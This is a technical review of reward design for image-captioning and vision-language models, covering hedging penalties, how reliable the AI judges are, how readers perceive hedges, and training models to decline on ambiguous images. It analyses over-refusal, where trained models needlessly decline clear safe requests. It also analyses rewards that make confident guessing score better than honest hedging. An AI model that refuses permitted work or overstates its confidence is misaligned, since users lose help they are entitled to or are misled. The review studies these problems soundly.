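A caption can include one hedge for every 90 words without penalty. A 180-word caption with seven hedges therefore has five too many and keeps exp(−0.5), or 61%, of its reward. One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%.

The program recognises hedges from a fixed list that includes "possibly", "perhaps", "appears", "might be" and "hard to tell", as well as alternatives such as "red or orange". The list also includes "about", "around" and "approximately", so "about 35 birds" uses up part of the quota. "Between 31 and 45 birds" and "at least 31 birds" match nothing on the list. The researchers describe a filter for harmless uses of "or", but none for harmless uses of "around", as in "a fence around the tree".

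They trained the model with the relative reward both with and without this penalty, using the middle set of severity weights.

| Training | Hedges per 100 words | Hallucinations per image | Omissions per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 1.75 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| With the penalty | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.80 |

The penalty for hedging cut the hedging rate by about half, to the equivalent of 1.8 hedges in a 200-word caption, just under the quota of two, compared with 3.5 without the penalty. Both figures come from trained models, so they show the penalty's effect but not how much the model hedged before reinforcement learning. Without that baseline, they are only indirect evidence that penalising false claims provoked the hedging.

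The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Hallucinations fell slightly, although they should have risen if the model had mostly been hedging wrong guesses and then started to state them flatly. But the change amounts to only about 13 hallucinations and 6 omissions across the 160 images, too few to draw a conclusion. A larger test on 3,000 images suggests that accuracy got worse. The model made 0.52 more errors per caption than Gemini without the penalty, and 0.68 more with it. Some of the lost hedges may have kept the model from stating wrong guesses as fact.

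### Doubt that the image justifies

The judge and the phrase counter apply different rules to the same sentence. The judge must decide whether the image is clear, but the counter never sees the image. The evaluation on the 160 images follows a third rule, under which a claim counts as a hallucination only if the image contradicts it. If the image can't settle the matter, the claim isn't counted. This is how their written rules would treat some possible statements about the flock:

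| Statement | Judge in training | Phrase counter | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25 birds are in open sky" | Error | No hedge | Hallucination |
| "Possibly 31 birds are in open sky" | Error, because the image is clear | One hedge | No hallucination |
| "The flock has about 35 birds" | Acceptable, because the tree hides some | One hedge | No hallucination |
| "The flock has 38 birds" | No specific rule | No hedge | No hallucination |

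The third statement is the most reasonable answer to a question the photograph leaves open, and the only one of the last three that the judge should clearly accept. Yet the counter counts it the same way as the needless hedge above it. The fourth statement claims more than anyone could know from the image, but neither the counter nor the evaluation marks it as a fault.

The quota allows a few justified hedges. Beyond it, an honest hedge can score worse than omitting the detail or guessing, even when the judge accepts the hedge. For example, a caption with ten differences from its reference and equally heavy errors on both sides gets a relative reward of 0.50. One excess hedge lowers that reward by 0.048, while leaving the detail out lowers it by 0.039 and getting it wrong lowers it by 0.050. An unhedged guess therefore loses less reward on average than a hedge if it has more than about a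 5% chance of being right.

With only five differences, the penalty for each error doubles, while the penalty for the hedge stays the same. Hedging is then penalised less than saying nothing, and it scores better than an unhedged guess with less than about a 52% chance of being right. So whether hedging improves the score depends partly on how many other differences the judge lists. A model has more reasons to hedge when a photograph is dim or crowded, but its quota for hedges doesn't increase.

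The evaluation can't detect overconfidence on ambiguous images because it ignores claims that the image neither confirms nor contradicts. A model could answer every ambiguous question with a confident guess without changing its hallucination count. Writing that the tree hides the total might even count as an omission if the human caption gave a number. The results therefore measure only how well the model avoids claims that the image contradicts.

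*CCCaption* and *BalCapRL* split a caption into claims, which makes hedges hard to score. If the judge turns "possibly a church" into "the building is a church", the hedged guess earns the same as a flat statement. If the judge keeps the hedge, "the building may be a church" is very hard to refute, so a model can avoid a penalty for almost any guess by adding "may". Neither treatment compares how sure the model sounds with how often it is right. *BalCapRL* also includes the absence of ambiguity in its language score. This may refer only to unclear phrasing, but a judge could mark down a justified hedge because of it. Rewards that favour hedges where they are warranted need to score the strength of the wording.

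### How far to trust the judge

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference captions, supplied the rewards and scored the final test. Three human experts checked about 300 of its hallucination and omission labels from that test and found 87% of them correct. That accuracy is good enough to detect large differences between models, but it gives less confidence in the difference of 0.08 hallucinations per image between the runs with and without the hedging penalty.

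The experts checked only errors that the judge had reported, so the 87% doesn't account for errors it missed. In the final test, the judge could compare each of the model's captions with one written by a person. When the researchers removed the human captions and had the judge work from the image alone, it reported 0.97 hallucinations per image instead of 1.52, and 0.44 omissions instead of 0.80, in the same model captions. Some of the extra errors it reported with the human captions could be false alarms, but the judge probably misses many errors when it has no human caption for comparison.

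The researchers also had GPT-5.2 judge the same captions. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both judges put the captions in the same order and about 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.54 for the number of hallucinations and 0.33 for the number of omissions. For hallucinations, it was 0.65 on captions from the model before reinforcement learning and 0.45 on captions from the model trained with the relative reward.

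The researchers say agreement fell because the remaining errors were subtler. But training against Gemini alone would have a similar effect even if they were no subtler, because it removes the errors Gemini detects and leaves the ones it misses, some of which GPT-5.2 may detect. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to search captions from before and after training for errors, without relying on either judge's list.

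Human checks of another judge were less favourable. Lu and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to check captions from their own model and the four rivals, and it flagged 7,099 claims as false. Only 3,101 (44%) survived an automatic filter and the annotators' checks. The *VCap* reward agreed with the human ranking on 61.1% of caption pairs. The researchers compare this with 50% for random choice, but they counted ties as agreement, so random choice would probably have scored somewhat higher.

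If a judge often raises false alarms by rejecting correct details, a model can learn to omit or soften claims it had good reason to state plainly. Penalising hedges as well then makes omission the safer choice. The audits described here checked whether judges were right about false claims and omissions. They did not separately check whether judges can tell a needless hedge from a justified one, which the rule in *ClaimDiff-RL* requires them to do.

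## Hedged wording: how readers take it and attempts to train it

In *ClaimDiff-RL*, "possibly a church" and "appears to be a church" each count as one hedge, even if readers hear more doubt in one than in the other. A reward for the right amount of doubt needs a finer scale that assigns each wording a probability. Those probabilities have to come from readers, because a wrong claim misleads them more when they hear more confidence in it.

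### What probability readers hear

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the perceived decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would give it of being true, judging only from the response. They prompted Gemini Ultra to estimate this probability for hedged answers and compared its estimates with an earlier survey, in which people assigned probabilities to 18 phrases such as "almost certain", "probably" and "about even". The estimates generally agreed with people's answers. But people gave a range of probabilities for each phrase, so any single value for "probably" will be too high for some readers and too low for others.

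Models use far more than 18 hedging phrases. For *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four language models write hedged answers at five levels of confidence, then paid crowd workers to rate 10,000 of them from 0 to 100. Each answer got five ratings. The researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average that their most careful workers had given for that confidence level.

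Only 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings passed the filter, and 1,622 answers kept the three ratings needed to stay in the dataset. Some of the discarded ratings were plainly careless, such as a 100 for an answer that declined the question. Others may have come from careful people who read the hedge differently. The remaining averages therefore make readers seem to agree more than they do.

Tao and colleagues also trained a small program to predict the averages from the wording. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 13.5 when they asked GPT-5 for a number directly. The program takes almost no compute to run, so a trainer could use it to score the many thousands of sentences that reinforcement learning produces.

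### Whether readers act on a hedge

A reader may notice a hedge and rely on the answer anyway. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. The researchers combined these choices with GPT-4o's error rate on translated exam questions.

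| Language | Participants relied on strongly confident wording | GPT-4o was wrong when it used such wording | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column estimates how often someone would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer. The comparison is rough because the two rates come from different questions and GPT-4o is now an old model.

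The Japanese results matter most for designing a reward. When GPT-4o was asked to express certainty or doubt with each answer, 59% of the expressions it wrote in Japanese were weak, such as "I think". But the same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. A scale built from English readers would therefore overstate how cautious a hedge makes Japanese readers.

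People also tended to rely on plain statements, with no marker of certainty, even more than on strongly confident ones. A statement like "There are 25 birds" should therefore sit near the top of the scale.

### Readers who can't check the image

Blind and low-vision people use image descriptions daily and can't compare them with the picture. *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) studied six blind or visually impaired people and found that they trusted automatic captions a lot. When a caption didn't fit its context, participants made up details to reconcile the two.

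MacLeod and colleagues also explored captions with a warning that they might be wrong, either in words ("there's a small chance I could be wrong") or as a number ("there's a 20% chance I could be wrong"). Such a warning suits a one-sentence caption. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) point out that it can't show which claims in a paragraph are doubtful.

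Chen and her co-authors tried showing readers where descriptions disagree. They collected nine descriptions of each image, three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Fifteen blind and low-vision people then looked for unreliable claims in one description, in a list of all nine, or in a merged version with a summary of agreements and disagreements. The merged version would, for example, describe a table top as "marble or glass or wood".

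| Participants read | Claims flagged per image | Flagged claims that were false or unverifiable | Flagged claims that were sound | Average reliability rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged version and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged almost five times as many claims with the merged version, and a smaller share of the flagged claims were sound. Part of the increase is unavoidable, since nine descriptions contain more errors than one. The researchers also chose all nine images for being difficult or open to interpretation. Lower trust was reasonable for these images, but the study can't show whether participants would also have lost trust in accurate descriptions of easy images.

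In participants' remarks about individual descriptions, five of the 24 flags came from uncertain wording. One participant asked why a description used "appears to be" about a baseball card but named the team without a hedge. Another thought a chart description was very reliable because it never used "perhaps" or "there may be", though it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Thirteen other flags came from missing detail, so a model that leaves out doubtful claims may also lose the reader's trust.

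The merged version could also show how many of the nine descriptions supported each detail. On average, participants ranked counts for each model first, percentages second, no indication of support third, and phrases such as "poorly supported" last. Several found the phrases ambiguous or confusing. The sample is small, but the ranking suggests that some users would rather have numbers than hedges.

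Those percentages can mislead because they measure agreement among descriptions. If three of nine descriptions mention a television, the television gets 33%, even if the other six just left it out. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned the country.

### Scoring a hedged claim

A program can score a hedge as it would a stated percentage if it has a scale that maps words to probabilities. It separates the claim from the hedge, looks up the probability that the wording conveys, and has a judge check the claim alone against the image. The Brier score then measures the gap between that probability and the judge's verdict. The table shows this scoring for two photographs, one of two dogs and one of a dog and a fox. Its probabilities are illustrative and don't come from a reader study.

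| Wording | Perceived probability | Brier score if there are two dogs | Brier score if one is a fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two dogs" | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| "Probably two dogs" | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| "Possibly two dogs" | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Lower is better, so the flat statement scores best when the claim is true and "possibly" when it is false. When the photograph could be either case, the model's best choice is the wording whose probability is closest to the one it assigns to the claim. It should write "two dogs" if that probability is above 82.5%, "probably" between 55% and 82.5%, and "possibly" below 55%. A phrase counter can't produce this pattern because it penalizes every hedge. As with numerical confidence, the reward would also need a score for correctness and a penalty for each claim.

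Disagreement among readers changes these thresholds. Suppose half of them take "probably" to mean 0.5 and half take it to mean 0.9. The mean is still 0.7, but the variance adds 0.04 to the average Brier score, whether the claim is true or false. If everyone still takes the flat statement to mean 0.95, the model should now use it at 74.5% confidence or above. A reward that accounts for this disagreement favours wording that readers interpret similarly, even if their average interpretation is slightly off.

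*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds this spread into a lexicon for text-only models. Each hedge gets a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α ÷ (α + β), and a larger sum α + β means closer agreement. For example, α = 7 and β = 3 give a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.14, while α = 1.4 and β = 0.6 give the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.26.

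To fill the lexicon, the researchers had a language model insert each hedge into statements that nobody could verify, so that knowledge of the subject wouldn't affect the ratings. Several other language models then rated how confident each statement sounded. The finished system changes the wording of an answer after the model has written it:

1. It estimates the confidence of the original answer as a beta distribution.
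2. It corrects the mean by Platt scaling and leaves the spread alone.
3. It finds the hedges in the lexicon whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the answer with those hedges as a guide.

Yeh and colleagues report that calibration improved by up to 58% on the kinds of question used to fit the correction. But their "readers" are language models, so the lexicon reflects how much models disagree about a hedge, and people may disagree more. The method still matters for images because it needs no reinforcement learning, so anyone who trains a model by rewarding hedging should show that it places hedges better than a rewriting program would.

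Yona and colleagues instead compare the perceived probability with how consistently the model gives the same answer across 20 further samples, whether or not the answer is true. Their score falls if a model hedges an answer it always gives, or states without hedging an answer it often contradicts. But a model can give the same wrong count on every run, so a reward meant to protect users from misperceptions has to check whether the claim is true.

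### Attempts to train hedging on images

*Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (2016) describes an early system that adjusted its wording without training the caption generator to hedge. A separate classifier estimated the quality of each caption. If the classifier's confidence fell below 0.25, the system replaced the caption with a vaguer template, such as "this image is about" followed by the main concept. This reduced the share of captions that people rated bad or embarrassing.

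The limited direct evidence on training a vision-language model to do both consists mainly of one method for short visual questions and one master's thesis.

He, Polisetty and colleagues (2025), in *MMBoundary*, trained LLaVA-NeXT 7B to add a statement of confidence to every sentence of its reasoning. They first scored the model's uncertainty about each sentence with four signals, weighted equally:

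- the average log probability of its words
- the average entropy, or spread, of the model's choices at each word
- a version of the log probability that gives more weight to words that matter for the meaning
- CLIPScore, which measures how well the sentence matches the image

They sorted the scores into five levels and wrote 40 statements for each. The lowest level includes "but I can't confirm this", the second lowest "it might not be right", and the highest "with no doubts at all". They inserted these statements into the model's own reasoning, which gave about 55,000 sentences for supervised fine-tuning.

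The confidence levels depend on how a sentence's uncertainty score compares with the model's average. A sentence falls into one of the two most confident levels unless its uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above that average. If the scores followed a bell curve, 84% of sentences would sound highly or fully confident, however often the model was wrong. The written examples therefore teach the model to express relative doubt, and reinforcement learning has to tie that doubt to accuracy.

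For that stage, the researchers used PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm that GRPO adapts. A program matches each statement the model writes to the closest one in the five lists and converts its level to a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward adds three averages over the sentences, with equal weight:

R = average of z + average of [1 − 2(c − z)²] + average of [1 − 2(c − s)²]

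Here z is 1 if the sentence matches a reference chain of reasoning written by GPT-4o and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the model's internal confidence from the four signals. The middle term is a Brier reward. The last term rewards the model for reporting its internal confidence, which moves the best value of c away from the true probability and toward s. If sentences of a certain kind are right half the time but have an internal confidence of 0.9, the best c is 0.7, midway between the two. The reward therefore allows some overconfidence on errors where the model's internal confidence is high.

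The table shows accuracy and the average gap between c and z for each sentence. A-OKVQA was one of the two training sources, and CulturalVQA was new to the model. SaySelf is an earlier method that trains one confidence for the whole response.

| Training | A-OKVQA accuracy | A-OKVQA sentence gap | CulturalVQA accuracy | CulturalVQA sentence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, confidence requested in words | 67.5% | 0.554 | 35.4% | 0.594 |
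| SaySelf | 73.4% | 0.384 | 41.7% | 0.437 |
| MMBoundary, written examples only | 76.8% | 0.427 | 41.9% | 0.456 |
| MMBoundary, with reinforcement learning | 83.5% | 0.304 | 44.8% | 0.361 |

Reinforcement learning improved every column, but the sentence gap is a poor measure of calibration because it favours overstated confidence. If 70% of a model's sentences are right and it gives each one a calibrated confidence of 0.7, the average gap is 0.42. If it gives each one a confidence of 1, the gap falls to 0.30. The improvement could therefore come partly from bolder wording and partly from better answers.

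AUROC is more informative. He and colleagues report 0.664 on A-OKVQA, slightly below SaySelf's 0.687, and 0.711 on CulturalVQA, where SaySelf had 0.626. When they skipped the written examples and went straight to reinforcement learning, AUROC was at or below chance on all three test sets. That fits the earlier point that a reward can only reinforce wording the model already sometimes produces. The paper doesn't give the AUROC after training on the written examples alone, so we can't tell whether the reward improved where the model expresses doubt or only how much it expresses overall.

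The trained model's ordinary calibration error on A-OKVQA was 0.316. Because the model was right 83.5% of the time, it could be overconfident by at most 16.5 points on average, so overconfidence can explain at most about half of that error. Unless the researchers computed the error in an unusual way, the model must often have expressed doubt about answers that were right.

The set-up limits what the results can show about descriptions. A true sentence counts as wrong if GPT-4o's reference doesn't contain it, so the model's confidence is partly a prediction of what GPT-4o would mention. Every sentence in the training examples ends with a statement of confidence, so the model learns which statement to attach but not when to leave one out. The researchers also assigned the five levels themselves, without asking readers what probability each statement conveys.

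In *Using Vision and Language models for Uncertainty-Aware Image Captioning*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Brink (2025) used the HL Dataset, in which people captioned different aspects of an image, including the rationale behind what it shows. He added hedges to the captions according to their confidence scores, then trained an older model, BLIP-2, with supervised learning and PPO.

Fine-tuning improved the model's use of hedging expressions, but the doubt it expressed didn't consistently match human raters' expectations. PPO was unstable, which Brink attributes to having too few reference captions for a reliable reward. The metrics used to compare captions also had problems. BLEURT, which scores a caption's similarity to a reference, gave hedged captions lower scores, so a reward based on it could train the model to drop hedges even where they are appropriate. BERTScore overstated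 similarity, and SBERT was steadier but insensitive to how certain a caption sounded.

This is one student's project with a single small model, so its failure is weak evidence of what a larger model could learn. The training captions may also have contributed to the failure, since the original human captions disagreed with the new raters even more, on average, than the model's did. A model trained on people's confidence learns where people are unsure. That could help when an image is ambiguous, such as when nobody can tell why a man is running, but it doesn't reveal the model's own errors, such as miscounting birds.

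### Learning when to hedge

A model can learn to hedge more often without learning which claims deserve it. Take 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and use the illustrative values of 0.95 for a flat statement and 0.4 for "possibly":

| Model's behaviour | Flat claims that are true | Hedged claims that are true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 80 of 100 | – | 0.183 |
| Hedges 20 claims at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0.210 |
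| Hedges 20 mostly doubtful claims | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 0.122 |

The two models that hedge do so equally often, so counting hedges doesn't distinguish them. Random hedging is worse than none, because it casts doubt on 16 true claims while softening four false ones. Researchers can test for random hedging by shuffling a trained model's hedges among its claims and rescoring the result. If the score barely changes, the model has learned only how often to hedge.

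Prompting alone gives mixed results on text-only questions. When Yona and colleagues told GPT-4 and Gemini models to hedge if uncertain, the models sometimes did, but their hedges were only weakly related to how consistent their answers were. Tao and colleagues had more success with newer models. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, a similar instruction raised the AUROC of the confidence expressed in GPT-5 mini's wording from 0.543 to 0.602. When they asked the same model to give its confidence as a number, the AUROC was 0.739. GPT-5 mini could therefore separate its right and wrong answers better than its hedges showed, so training could improve the wording even if the model learns nothing new about its errors.

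## Training experiments: declining when the image does not settle the question

Users may act on an answer even when it is hedged. Someone who asks about a picture of unlabelled capsules and reads "probably vitamins" may swallow one, so a model might do better to decline to identify them. But a model that declines every question also declines all the ones it should, so a higher rate of declining is little evidence by itself that training worked. The trained model has to decline when the image does not settle the question and still answer when it does.

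### Marking the description and the judgement separately

Reddy and colleagues trained models to describe the image, judge whether that description supports a conclusion, and then reply to the user. HumblePRM is a process reward model, which marks each step of the reasoning as right or wrong.

In the paper's example, the model correctly describes capsules with no label and nothing nearby to identify them. It then declares the scene clearly safe and gives advice as if they were vitamins. A judge that marks only the outcome would call this reply wrong, but it would give the same mark to a model that had imagined a vitamin label and reasoned sensibly from it. HumblePRM marks the two cases differently:

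| Model's reasoning | Description | Judgement | Reply | Outcome-only mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the missing label and declines | right | right | right | right |
| Notes the missing label but treats the capsules as safe | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Imagines a vitamin label and gives advice | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

HumblePRM learned these marks from 3,000 examples written by three language models. The models were told to get every step right in 1,500 examples, misdescribe the image in 750, and draw an overconfident conclusion from an accurate description in the other 750. Half of the 3,000 examples used ambiguous images, and the rest used clearly safe or clearly unsafe ones.

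The researchers used image generators to produce the ambiguous pictures from templates, each ending with an instruction to keep it uncertain what the scene shows. The requests are for practical help, not identification. "How should I store this long term?" is typical, because a confident answer would be harmful if the picture showed something dangerous.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 2B on 1,000 of the examples to teach it the three-step format, and trained it with GRPO on 2,500 new image-request pairs. For comparison, they trained a second copy with an outcome-only judge. That judge had the same design and was trained on the same examples, but with a label only for the final reply.

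Those labels already counted a confident answer to an ambiguous image as wrong, so the comparison tests whether marking the steps helps, not whether declining deserves a reward. Part of any benefit could also come from having more marks. GRPO has no training signal when all the replies to a request get the same score, and the researchers sampled only four replies per request. If each reply has a 90% chance of passing a right-or-wrong judge, all four get the same score about two thirds of the time. Three marks per reply would produce fewer of these ties.

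The separate marks may also matter less in training than in the table. If the program adds them into one reward, the overconfident reply and the misperceiving reply each earn one mark out of three, so basic GRPO treats them alike.

### More declining on ambiguous images

The researchers tested the models on 1,200 clear cases from MSSBench and 931 ambiguous ones from MM-SafetyBench, two existing safety benchmarks. On the ambiguous images, a reply counted as correct only if the model declined because of the ambiguity. Confident answers and confident refusals both counted as wrong.

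| Model and training | Accuracy on clear images | Declined because of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B, before training | 47.42% | 48.66% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, outcome-only | 54.67% | 48.34% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, HumblePRM | 54.08% | 61.55% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, before training | 60.08% | 58.97% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, outcome-only | 62.58% | 55.42% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HumblePRM | 63.17% | 63.59% |

For Qwen, HumblePRM raised the rate of justified declining by about 13 points, while outcome-only training left it unchanged. Both kinds of training improved accuracy on clear images by about the same amount. Gemma, a larger model from a different family, gained only 4.6 points over the untrained model. With 931 cases, sampling error alone gives that gain a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 9 points. The researchers trained each model once per condition, so the variation between runs is unknown.

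To measure needless declining, the researchers had GPT-5.4, the judge in the first test, score replies again under a different rubric. The rubric had three categories: the model helped because the scene looked safe, declined because the evidence was ambiguous, or failed to answer for some other reason.

| Model and training | Declined on ambiguous images | Declined on clear safe images |
|---|---|---|
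| Qwen 3.5 2B, before training | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, outcome-only | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, HumblePRM | 91.1% | 4.84% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, before training | 12.1% | 0.17% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, outcome-only | 28.5% | 1.25% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, HumblePRM | 38.8% | 1.76% |

Compared with outcome-only training, HumblePRM made Qwen decline more often when declining was justified and less often when it was not. It made Gemma decline slightly more often in both cases. Qwen trained with HumblePRM still needlessly declined about one clear request in 20, compared with about one in 400 for the untrained model.

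The rates in the two tables can't be compared, as the researchers warn. One reason seems to be that they have different denominators. Under the second rubric, the shares of ambiguous images on which a model helped and declined always add up to 100%, so the researchers apparently left out the third category, flat refusals. Suppose a model gives 100 replies to ambiguous images, declining 60 because of the ambiguity, helping with 6 and flatly refusing 34. Its rate of declining because of the ambiguity would be 60% under the first rubric and 91% (60 out of 66) under the second.

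Leaving replies out of the denominator can only raise the share, so it can't explain why the figure for untrained Gemma falls from 59% to 12%. The judge must have counted at least 47% of all Gemma's replies as declining because of ambiguity under the first rubric but not under the second. The first rubric forced every reply into one of two categories, so a reply such as "I can't find the product you mention" may have been put in the one for ambiguity. The researchers suggest that outcome-only training made Gemma more confident, since its score in the first table fell from 59% to 55%. But under the second rubric, the same training more than doubled its rate of declining.

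### What the test images had in common

The researchers counted a training image as ambiguous only if GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all agreed that it was too unclear, abstract or lacking in context to be confidently judged safe or unsafe. They chose the test images by a looser rule. No people checked the models' labels, and GPT-5.4 also judged the replies.

Some of the chosen cases fit only the looser rule. In one, the user says the image shows a financial product and asks for investment advice, but the picture shows cardboard boxes in a warehouse. The picture is clear enough but doesn't match the request, and the trained model was right to reply that it couldn't identify any product.

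In another example, the user asked how to compile a profile of an individual, and the picture showed people standing in a field. The HumblePRM version declined, but it cited a concern about surveillance and did not mention any uncertainty about the picture. That may be a good refusal, but it is weak evidence that the model has learned to report visual uncertainty.

The models may also have learned a shortcut, declining whenever a picture looks generated. All the ambiguous training images came from image generators, while the clear ones came from existing datasets that include ordinary photographs. Using three generators prevents a model from relying on the look of any one of them, but it could still rely on features they share. The ambiguous test images were also generated, so the test wouldn't expose this shortcut. The same shortcut was available in outcome-only training, so it doesn't obviously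 explain HumblePRM's advantage, but ruling it out would require testing on real ambiguous photographs.

All the tests concern safety, and none involves counting birds behind a tree. A model could learn to be careful with unlabelled capsules without learning to say that leaves hide part of a flock. The marks also do little to help a model that sees poorly, because they penalise misperception, which is useful, but don't reward the model for doubting its own count. If it wrongly reports 25 birds in open sky and then confidently answers "25", it loses the mark for the description, but its judgement follows from what it described. If it wrongly describes the sky as too blurred to count and declines to answer, it loses the same mark.

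### Paying for the reason

A reward can also depend on whether the model explains correctly why it declined. *Abstain-R1* (2026) does this for text-only models. Its training questions are labelled as answerable or unanswerable, and a small verifier model compares the explanation with a reference.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | "I don't know" with the correct explanation |
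|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Suppose a model is asked for the size of the flock under this scoring rule. Let u be its estimated probability that the picture can't settle the question, and p its estimated probability of counting correctly if the picture can. Answering scores (1 − u)p on average, and declining with the correct explanation scores u − (1 − u). The model should therefore decline when u is above (1 + p)/(2 + p), which is 60% if p is one half. If it can't explain what is missing, the threshold rises to 83% for the same p. The extra credit for explanations thus encourages a model to decline sooner when it can point to the tree than when it can't identify the problem.

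Like the judge's rule in *ClaimDiff-RL*, this reward discourages a model from expressing doubt about its own counting. For the birds in open sky, "I don't know" loses 1 point, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. A trainer who wants to encourage honesty both about what the image shows and about the model's own ability could keep this reward for questions the image does not settle and use a calibrated confidence score for the rest.

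### Refusing more without recognising more

Instructions alone can change how often a model declines. Wang and Nalisnick, in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that telling models to abstain when uncertain made them nearly perfectly robust in several tests with natural images. The instruction didn't work for classifying galaxy shapes, where the models lacked the knowledge to judge their own uncertainty. In *VirtueBench* (2026), which tests models on long videos, Qwen3-VL models refused unanswerable questions more reliably when instructed to answer honestly. Models in MM-AQA also tended not to decline under an ordinary prompt.

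In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) compared instructions with training. They gave three models 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images and sorted the replies into answers and three kinds of refusal: for lack of evidence, on safety grounds, and without a clear reason. They also flagged replies that both refused and tried to answer. The fine-tuned models in this table had trained on 10,000 examples of unanswerable questions.

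| Model | Refused, no instruction | Refused, told to do so if evidence is lacking | Refused after fine-tuning, no instruction | Refused and answered at once after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 40.9% | 87.7% | 27.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 65.4% | 90.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 65.0% | 94.9% | 17.7% |

Fine-tuning had by far the larger effect, but many of the resulting replies contradicted themselves by both refusing and answering. Before fine-tuning, fewer than 3% of replies to the bare questions did this. A user who reads "The image doesn't show this, but there are 38" still gets the unsupported number.

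Preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, had less predictable effects. One such method, DPO, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate to 88.7% but InternVL3-8B's only from 26.6% to 31.1%.

The instructions also didn't reliably get the models to judge the evidence. A vague instruction to refuse any request that "should not be answered" raised refusal rates to between 55% and 57%. For InternVL3-2B, this was higher than the rate with the instruction about evidence. Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it lowered refusal rates by about 8 points in both InternVL models and raised them by 15 in Qwen. The image and the question were the same each time, so the available evidence can't explain these changes.

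Without an instruction, the models refused 28% to 71% of the questions built on a false premise, but only 5% to 17% of those with vague descriptions. Questions about something that isn't in the picture seem easier to refuse than questions that could mean several things.

Suresh and colleagues also made models refuse more often without any training. They averaged a model's activations over questions it had refused, subtracted the average over questions it had answered, and added a fixed amount of the difference while the model wrote new replies. Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of model and instruction, by 1 to 15 points. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect in the two conditions where the researchers tried them. But all the questions used for both averages were unanswerable, so the difference reflects a readiness to refuse and can't by itself distinguish questions that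 the image settles from questions that it doesn't.

None of the trained models refused a simple request to explain what was in an image. Accuracy on MMMU, a multiple-choice test, changed by at most about two points, which is evidence against widespread refusal. Neither check covers specific, answerable questions about ordinary photographs, where needless refusal is most likely. A model that refuses 95% of unanswerable questions might also refuse to count 31 birds in plain view. A fairer test would pair each unanswerable question with a similar answerable one, such as counting the same flock when an oak hides some of the birds and when all of them are visible.

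### Declining without losing correct answers

Average accuracy can hide how often a model declines questions it could answer. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) compared ways of teaching a model to choose "none of the above" when the right option was missing, the options didn't fit the question, or the image didn't match it. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that had already learned to answer multiple-choice questions about images. For each method, Zhang counted how many of the model's correct answers to 5,626 answerable questions turned into errors, and how many errors the method corrected.

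Zhang's own method, ReFrain, leaves the model unchanged. A probe reads the scores the model gives to every possible first word of its answer and estimates whether the question is answerable. If the estimate falls below a threshold, a program replaces the answer with "none of the above". He uses separate questions to set the threshold as high as possible while keeping the number of lost correct answers within a chosen limit.

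| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Correct answers lost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| Same probe, ordinary 50% threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| CLIP-UP EmbLoRA | 64.7% | 62 | 41 |
| Fine-tuning on unanswerable questions | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

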